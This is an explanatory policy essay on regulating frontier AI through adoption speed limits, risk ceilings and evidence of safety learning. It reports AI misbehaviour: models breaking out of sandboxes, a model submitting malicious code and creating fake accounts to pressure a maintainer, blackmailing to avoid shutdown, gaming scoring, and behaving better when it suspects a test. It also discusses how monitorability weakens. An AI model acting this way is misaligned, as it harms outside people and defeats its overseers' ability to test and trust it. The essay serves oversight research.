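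A sector should switch when

*αQ*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the extra output this year. *Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> measure the quality of the old and new technologies, and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μλη* is the chance this year of a disaster that the sector cannot escape, where *η* is the chance that it cannot switch back. The term in brackets is the sector's total future loss from such a disaster, which depends on the damage *δ*, the growth rates *g* of the two technologies, and the rate *ρ* at which people discount the future.

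In one example, the damage would be three times a sector's output, and the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year while the old one grows by 2 per cent. After 35 years, the new technology produces about 23 per cent more than the old one, and the yearly chance of an inescapable disaster is only about 0.1 per cent. But the loss would equal about 226 years of the sector's output with the old technology, so the expected yearly loss roughly equals the yearly gain, and the sector should switch at about that point.

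Acemoglu and Lensman find that it takes about 40 years for every sector to switch in this example, and almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its greatest benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The long waits depend on the assumption that the damage never ends and keeps growing, so they don't show how long AI adoption should take.

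Companies that pay for only part of the damage they cause adopt a new technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, for example if disinformation harms democracy but earns money for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-harm sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some such rule is better than no regulation.

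Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Under this assumption, a developer's own tests and repairs don't speed up learning, and a waiting period works as well as a condition based on safety learning. Early robotaxis show why the assumption may be wrong, since rare faults take many miles to appear and small fleets cover those miles slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying early adoption as an experiment. The economist Joshua Gans has since modelled learning that comes from adoption itself. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, such learning generally favours faster adoption.

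### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning. A firm learns by doing when it scales up a technology, and by waiting when it holds the scale fixed. Scaling up risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after many people have used a product for a long time, so neither a short large trial nor a long small one would reveal them.

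The firm in this model knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The regulator does not know what the firm might learn, or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The regulator caps the scale in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns. It neither taxes nor rewards the firm for operating below the cap.

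In symbols, the firm chooses a scale *x*<sub>*t*</sub> in each period *t*, with

*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>*t*</sub>

The first inequality means that the firm cannot reverse an expansion, and *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the cap. The regulator sets the caps by working out how it would expand the technology if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. It chooses the path that maximises the expected sum of *β*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*v*(*θ*, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *v* is the benefit to society, *θ* indicates whether the technology is good or bad, and *β* discounts later periods.

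A one-period example shows how the guarantee works. Suppose that expanding a technology brings society a benefit of 10 if safe and a loss of 30 if harmful. The firm receives the whole benefit but bears only half the loss. Society should expand if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent, but the firm wants to expand if the chance is below 40 per cent. The regulator puts the chance at 20 per cent, so its cap allows the expansion. The table covers 100 such technologies, of which 20 are harmful.

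| What firms privately learn | What they do | Total benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Expand all 100 | 200 |
| 20 technologies each have a 50% chance of harm | Drop those 20 and expand the rest | 400 |
| 40 technologies each have a 30% chance of harm | Expand all 100 | 200 |

When the news is bad enough, firms hold back without an order from the regulator, because even their share of the loss outweighs the gain. Holding back is also better for society, which bears more of the loss. In models with several periods, a firm also has a reason to slow down while it is still unsure. It cannot reverse an expansion, so staying small now lets it avoid the harm if worse news arrives later.

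The firms do not stop after milder bad news. Society would gain 280 instead of 200 if they dropped the 40 doubtful technologies, but the cap does not make them do so. The rule does guarantee that society is no worse off than if the firms had learned nothing. If firms bore none of the harm, they would never slow down voluntarily, and the cap would be the only protection.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, explain why the limit should be hard. If harms are rare and extreme, a long period without a disaster can keep a firm just optimistic enough to continue when society would prefer it to stop. NASA's managers were similarly reassured each time a shuttle lost foam and landed safely. A hard cap stops such a firm from expanding further, but under a tax that rises steadily with scale, the firm may keep paying and expanding, with no limit on the possible loss to society.

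### Rules a regulator will keep

A regulator may announce a rule and later wish to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would clearly serve it better from then on. They describe three ways that a rule can fail this test:

- A firm may stop or continue in order to influence the next rule.
- The regulator may rule out a possibility that the original rule was designed to handle.
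- It may lose its reason to follow through once the technology has reached a larger scale.

Several rules can give the same worst-case guarantee, but only the adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent. If a regulator added a bonus for firms that expanded all the way to the cap, it would tempt a worried firm to keep expanding, so the regulator would later do better by removing the bonus. A speed limit with no bonus leaves the firm free to slow down and catch up with the cap later.

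This makes the cap more believable. If a developer knows that the regulator will want to keep the rule, it has less reason to rush or stall in the hope of changing it.

### Should a documented lesson raise the cap?

In these models, the cap depends on what the regulator knows, and a firm's report does not change it directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) state that the boundary should respond only to changes in the regulator's belief.

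Suppose a law let a developer double its number of users each time it documented a safety lesson. Both safe and unsafe developers would then write convincing reports. If they were equally likely to do so, a regulator who put the risk of harm at 20 per cent before reading a report should still put it at 20 per cent afterwards, and should leave the cap on users unchanged.

A test that the developer has not seen could change the estimated chance of harm. Suppose a safe system passes it 90 per cent of the time and a harmful one 10 per cent of the time. A pass would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, and a failure would raise it to about 69 per cent. The regulator would have good reason to raise the cap after a pass or lower it after a failure.

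A genuine lesson can also be bad news, because it may reveal a fault the regulator did not know about and suggest there are others. An automatic reward would then force the regulator to allow more users just when it had become more worried. The regulator would want to break its promise, so the rule would not be time-consistent.

One objection to leaving reports out is that developers may do less safety research if it earns them nothing. The 2024 paper partly answers this with a model in which the firm chooses how much to spend on learning. The firm still wants to learn because it bears some of the harm, and a fixed fee with a hard cap remains the best rule in the worst case.

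The other, more serious objection is that the 2026 model assumes the regulator learns more with scale and time, whatever the firm wants. In practice, the developer holds much of the evidence about an AI model and would expect a lower cap if it disclosed bad results. A regulator may therefore need to reward disclosure, for example by reducing penalties for faults that developers report themselves and basing the cap only on independent tests.

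### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A slow expansion also gives researchers time to make the technology safer. How much this helps depends on how productive their work is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, examines whether a regulator can still make two promises: that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling, as in the AI Futures Project's risk limit, and that no level of ability will arrive more than a set time late, so that a rival cannot catch up.

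In the model, a developer divides its compute among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. Safety research builds up knowledge that also protects against later models. The danger at any moment is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed) *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *λ* is the monthly rate of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. *h* is the danger of running the current model, and *k* × speed is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the danger.

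Gan's scenario runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The argument has four steps:

1. Without safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month. (This is a rate, so it can exceed 1.) The ceiling is 0.0492, about 57 times lower.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. If the developer used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. All of them would take at least 17.2 months.
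4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.

The 17.2 months assume that research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, which the paper calls the fitted value. At half that productivity, the work would take twice as long and miss the deadline. If *a* is productivity as a fraction of the fitted value, the regulator can keep both promises only if

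*a* ≥ 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

This is a minimum, because a developer that spent all 30 months on safety research would have no compute left to build the final model. Gan also describes a workable plan, in which the developer spends the first 12 months only on safety research and then develops its models at the original pace. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs 12.5 per cent of it instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety. This plan needs a productivity of at least 0.69, mainly because advancing to the final model doubles the danger and requires one more halving.

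| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Customers' loss over five years under Gan's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% of the value of services |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent risk.

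Under the plan with the 13 per cent loss, customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is that low because services become so much more valuable towards the end. The 4.1 per cent plan starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then divides the compute more evenly. Customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years' services, and an 8 per cent risk would remain.

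Given these figures, a developer has a reason to show that its safety research works. Evidence that raised the lowest plausible productivity from 0.69 to 1 could shorten the safety-only period from 12 months to 7.5 and reduce customers' losses by more than two thirds. The evidence would have to show that research reduces the danger of later, stronger models, so a report on one repaired fault would not be enough.

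Gan also uses the model to test whether a pause for safety research should wait for more capable AI systems, from which Amodei argues researchers can learn more. In Gan's scenario, an immediate 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting is clearly better only if, in addition to this productivity gain, half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later systems. The best start is then after about nine months, which lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than an immediate pause.

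### Taking compute from customers or from research

A regulator that wants a developer to do more safety research must decide where the compute should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Customers lose either way, because slower capability research delays better models.

Whether to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research compute once the final model exists. If customers can then use nearly all of it, they lose a lot from delay, and giving them less compute in the meantime causes a smaller loss. If they would still get less than about 63.5 per cent of the developer's compute, slowing capability research causes the smaller loss. The starting division of compute also matters. According to the paper, Anthropic's 2026 accounts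 show that paying customers make up no more than 27 to 38 per cent of its compute spending, and on those figures the compute should come from capability research.

In one example, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Spread evenly over that period, this would raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 per cent of compute. Doing more of the research early works better, because knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the danger. That schedule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, which is within one percentage point of the result from the best tested rule that also slows capability research.

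Compute is a poor measure of learning. The paper assumes that doubling safety compute from 5 to 10 per cent raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

### Numbers that rest on judgment

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's guesses about timing and risk, including a fall in risk from 75 to 40 per cent under a risk limit. Gan then fits the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would account for this fall. This implies that a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The threshold of 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a guessed value.

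Some conclusions hold even if the guesses change. Many experts put the risk far below 75 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk were lower and the regulator lowered its ceiling in proportion, the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 would stay the same. If development took 36 months at full speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers would lose 43 per cent of five years' services instead of 13 per cent.

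A ceiling can increase the total risk if safety research is weak. Suppose safety research has a quarter of its fitted productivity, and the models' danger is adjusted so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent. Gan's version of the ceiling then delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk to 95 per cent. The monthly danger is lower, but the developer runs dangerous models for many more months.

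Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid such guesses by proving what form a limit should take, but they do not say how high it should be. They wrote in June 2026 that AI might still be some distance from needing any limit, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems the next month.

### Evasion and harm during training

A rule that slows adoption, like the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose, would not have prevented that breach, because the model had not been released. Their analysis covers only harm from the use of a technology across the economy.

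The speed limit can cover development as well as release, but it works best when a firm can expand a little, look at the results and stop. A training run may not allow this, because the developer may discover a dangerous ability only when it tests a model that already has it. The regulator could reduce this problem with tests during training and smaller increases in the size of runs, as *Certified Safe* suggests.

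Gan's model includes the danger of training as part of *k* × speed. Moving more slowly lowers this danger in any one month but spreads it over more months, so the total stays the same unless safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

All of these results also assume that firms obey. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap, which no real regulator can impose. In the one-period example, if the regulator put the chance of harm at 30 per cent and refused the expansion, a firm that secretly went ahead would expect to gain 2.5, while the expected loss to society would be 2. If the regulator caught one such firm in ten, the fine would have to exceed 25 to deter them.

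A developer can also evade a limit by mislabelling its work. Under Gan's ceiling, a developer that slows down must move the freed compute into safety research. In the main scenario, the ceiling lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points. If a fifth of the compute labelled as safety research makes models more capable, the same kind of ceiling raises the risk by 24 points.

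## What would show that an AI developer has learned

If a developer can label ordinary research as safety work, the compute it sets aside for safety doesn't show how much it has learned. A regulator needs evidence that the developer understands a danger better and can reduce it. The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | How a developer could game it | What it costs to check |
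|---|---|---|
| A written lesson | Blame a cause that is quick to fix, or leave incidents out | A few days of reading, or a search of millions of records to see what is missing |
| A change to the model, its safeguards or working practices | Change something that did not cause the failure, or undo the change later | Repeated inspections |
| The failure has gone from the same test | Train the model on that test | A rerun, which is usually cheap |
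| The failure is absent from a new test | Train on many similar tests, or get hold of the new one early | Experts must write the test and replace it after use |
| A correct forecast of how the next model will behave | Predict something easy, or give a wide range | The new test, and a wait for the next model |

A developer's report that it fixed a problem is weak evidence that it has learned, because it may not have made the fix, or the fix may not work. Passing a familiar test is also weak evidence, because the model may pass only because the developer trained it on that test. Correctly forecasting how its next model will do on a new test is stronger evidence, because a new test is harder to prepare for and the developer must also know how that model will differ from the last.

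### Written lessons and repairs

An honest account of a failure can still be incomplete. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases of Claude models gaining access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, had left out some that it should have included. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident.

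Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as it had searched before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious. A regulator could not have known from the July report alone that the report left out an incident.

A change in practice is better evidence of learning because an inspector can confirm it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a serious incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. It then announced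 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing.

An outsider could verify each of those changes, and they would protect people even if a model misbehaved again. But they don't show whether the next model will attempt the same attack.

Changes to a model's training are harder to judge, because the same change can affect two models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could adopt different values depending on the documents. A regulator cannot assume that training that fixed a problem in one model will fix it in the next, just as the FAA could not assume that SpaceX's corrective actions would keep its filters clear.

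### Passing the same test and a new one

In 2025, Anthropic published research showing that AI models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it took that way. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

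| Training | Amount of text | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

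Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the failure rate on that test but did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. The advice examples, in which a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma, generalised better. The model trained on them also did best in an older version of Anthropic's general audit. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing good behaviour.

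Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem. It was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. This training also made its remaining misbehavior harder to find, because the test no longer revealed it.

The training data contained dilemmas similar to the test, not the test itself, so a regulator that wrote new blackmail stories would probably have seen the same improvement and concluded that the fault was gone. To find out whether the model has learned a more general lesson, the regulator needs to test it in a different kind of situation, such as ordinary office work where nobody threatens to shut it down.

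Researchers disagree about how often safety training spreads in this way. Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training.

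There is also evidence that a repair aimed at a known test can work beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

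All ten failures were already well understood and easy to measure, so this result may not hold for a new danger. Still, the result means a regulator should not dismiss a repair just because the developer used a public test to find it. But each of the agents' training runs took only about 30 minutes on a single chip. If developers can raise their scores on a published test with so little computing, a higher score is weak evidence by itself.

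Even an honest rerun can be too small to show that a model rarely fails. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. If a repaired model completed another 43 runs without a failure, the regulator could say with 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/*N* rule, only that it fails in less than about 7 per cent of runs. The regulator would need about 300 runs without a failure to say the same of 1 per cent.

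### The fall in sandbox violations from 39 to 3 per cent

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a developer can run a model without giving it access to other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often its models used files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

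This looks like strong evidence of learning, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment test. The low number of violations has at least three explanations, and each would justify a different decision at a gate.

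| Explanation | Likely behaviour in real use | What a regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the model to respect limits | About as good as in the test | Give credit for the lesson |
| The model behaves better when it suspects a test | Possibly much worse | Keep the current limit on access |
| The model often suspects a test, even in real work, and stays cautious | Good until it has reason to think the situation is real | Check records of real use before raising the limit |

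The two percentages come from different tests, but combining them shows how much the explanation matters. Suppose that in 96 of every 100 sandbox scenarios, Mythos 5.2 had also considered that the scenario might be a test. If all the violations occurred in the other four, its failure rate in those four would be about 78 per cent. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1 per cent with or without it. The overall rate would be 3.1 per cent in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

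Other evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested matters, but doesn't show how much. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, and in some of those transcripts it may have made no difference to safety.

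An outside experiment came closer to measuring the effect. It used Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model, given a task that tempted it to cheat, did so in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned a test of behaviour. The figures for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57 and 53 per cent.

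The drop from 57 to 34 per cent suggests that Anthropic improved the model, unless the new version often suspected a test without being told. The further drop to 7 per cent suggests that the model also behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In the same study, Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit weaknesses in how its work was scored about as often as Opus 5.5. The results came from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they still make it unreasonable to attribute the whole fall in sandbox violations to a lesson learned.

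A pass is less informative when a system can recognise that it is being tested. A pass on the unseen test cut a regulator's estimate of harm from 20 to about 3 per cent because harmful systems passed only 10 per cent of the time. If a harmful system recognised half of all tests and always behaved well in them, it would pass 55 per cent of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only to about 13 per cent.

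A developer should not be able to dismiss a failed test by arguing that the model knew it was a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

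AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in their studies of the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the dispute is over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested.

The question may become harder to settle. Evaluators often look for signs of test awareness in the reasoning a model writes while it works, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. A future model might mention tests in only 10 per cent of cases while still recognising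 them as often as earlier models did. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which would help if the methods prove reliable.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A developer's next model may also score better on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happens. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one ability score per model. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by ability.

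Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' ability. MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation with ability of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. That was higher than the average correlation between the ability tests themselves, which was about 0.68. Ren and colleagues call presenting gains in ability as gains in safety "safetywashing". They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with ability, because researchers struggle to guess it in advance.

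A regulator could subtract the part of a safety score that comes from a model's general ability. Suppose Fenwright's old model scored 70 on a safety benchmark and its new one scores 85. If other companies' models of the same ability as the new one average 84, only one of the 15 points gained might reflect something Fenwright learned about safety. The other 14 may still benefit users, since a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, but they would have come with any model that capable. Greater ability can also make deliberate misuse more dangerous.

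Later studies have found further problems with safety scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents on models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models, because 53 per cent of the records are unsafe and the scoring gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. The program would score 0.5, no better than guessing, on a measure that weighted safe and unsafe records equally.

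Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it judged only 4 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records correctly. It may have looked safe on the first test partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. Wang and colleagues do not consider the disagreement a fault, since the benchmarks measure different things. But a developer that could choose its own benchmark could pick the one that made its model look safest.

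In Wang and colleagues' data, the models with more knowledge completed more simulated retail tasks but did worse in fictional scenarios with an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information. A regulator would therefore have to measure separately how ability affects each danger.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks and found that safety consisted of three largely separate qualities rather than one general level. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Fenwright's model refused 91 per cent of requests for help with computer crime, but the regulator required 95. The company could reach 95 by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, without teaching it to recognise crime any better. Testing the model on matching harmless requests would reveal this.

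### Secret tests and registered forecasts

Keeping a test's questions secret prevents developers from training on them directly, but Kutasov and colleagues' results imply that this is not enough, because a developer that knows the type of test can write thousands of similar examples to train on. The regulator would have to vary the kind of situation as well as the wording.

Secret tests also lose value once they are used. If evaluators run them on the developer's own computers, staff may be able to read them in the logs afterwards. Running them out of the staff's reach would keep them secret for longer, but the developer would have to let its model weights leave its systems or allow a sealed workspace inside them. A regulator could use each test once and then publish it, so that the developer could challenge a faulty question. Writing a new set for every gate would be expensive, but would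 cost much less than a frontier training run. Secrecy also doesn't prevent test awareness, since a model can suspect it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions.

A developer that forecasts its test results must commit itself before it knows them. For example, it could predict with 90 per cent confidence that its next model will complete between 40 and 50 per cent of a new set of hacking tasks. Registering these forecasts would also make it harder to hide a test with unwelcome results, as drug companies did by leaving trials unpublished.

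To discourage vague forecasts, the regulator could use a standard scoring rule for ranges given with 90% confidence. The penalty is the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. A range of 40 to 50 gets a penalty of 10 points if the result falls inside it. If the result is 53, the penalty is 70 points, the same as for a range of 20 to 90. A developer gets the lowest expected penalty by giving the range it believes.

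A developer can receive a low penalty without understanding its models. One that assumed Mythos 5.2 would have the same sandbox violation rate as Opus 5.5 would have been wrong by only 0.2 percentage points. The regulator should therefore give credit only to forecasts that are more accurate than a simple guess, such as no change from the last model. It could also ask for 50 forecasts before training begins and check five at random, so that the developer could not adjust the finished model to fit a few known predictions.

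Forecasts are also limited as evidence because a developer may correctly predict that its model will be dangerous. Permissions should expand only if the result is acceptable as well as correctly predicted, so someone has to define "acceptable" in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological risk, but objected that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed it. Registering that number with a regulator would take almost no effort and would meet the objection.

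### Challenges by rivals and incident reports

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes letting developers look for faults in each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to try, and they would pay for the work themselves. But they also have a reason to exaggerate faults or withhold them until just before a competitor's gate. A regulator could require rivals to report faults within a few days of finding them, and accept only those its own staff can reproduce.

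Challenges would work better for public models than for internal ones, because rivals cannot access internal models without exposing the developer's secrets. Since there are few frontier developers, they might also agree to challenge one another less rigorously. Opening challenges to independent researchers would make such an agreement less useful. The experiment by peralice on Fable 5.2 appeared two days after the model's release.

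Incident reports provide evidence of risks that planned tests can miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which models that were supposed to be in simulations affected real systems.

A regulator that reduced penalties for self-reported incidents would still have to check whether developers search for them properly. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, so an auditor who read a random sample of a million would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The auditor could instead plant ten invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the developer's search finds. If the search missed four, the regulator would know not to rely on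 the developer's word that it had found no incidents.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient, as Ontario's driving schools were. Removing payment helps, but developers can influence evaluators in other ways. METR assessed Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, but METR (2026) states that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

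An earlier METR review gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But under these terms, readers see only the reviews a company allows to be published and cannot tell how many it has blocked. The reviewers also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not whether it left out evidence. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

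A regulator could collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign the evaluators, and give them a legal right to see records and publish their findings. A developer could ask the evaluators to withhold trade secrets or instructions for an attack, and the regulator would decide any dispute. This would cost more than voluntary reviews, and there may be too few qualified people who have not recently worked for one of the companies.

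Public evaluators need supervision too. AISI did not depend on Anthropic for funding, but it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the test that led to the attack on a real software project. Afterwards, AISI and Anthropic each investigated the model's behaviour and published their findings on the same day. A regulator deciding whether to widen access to the next model could read both, see where they disagreed, and order a new test to examine the disagreement.
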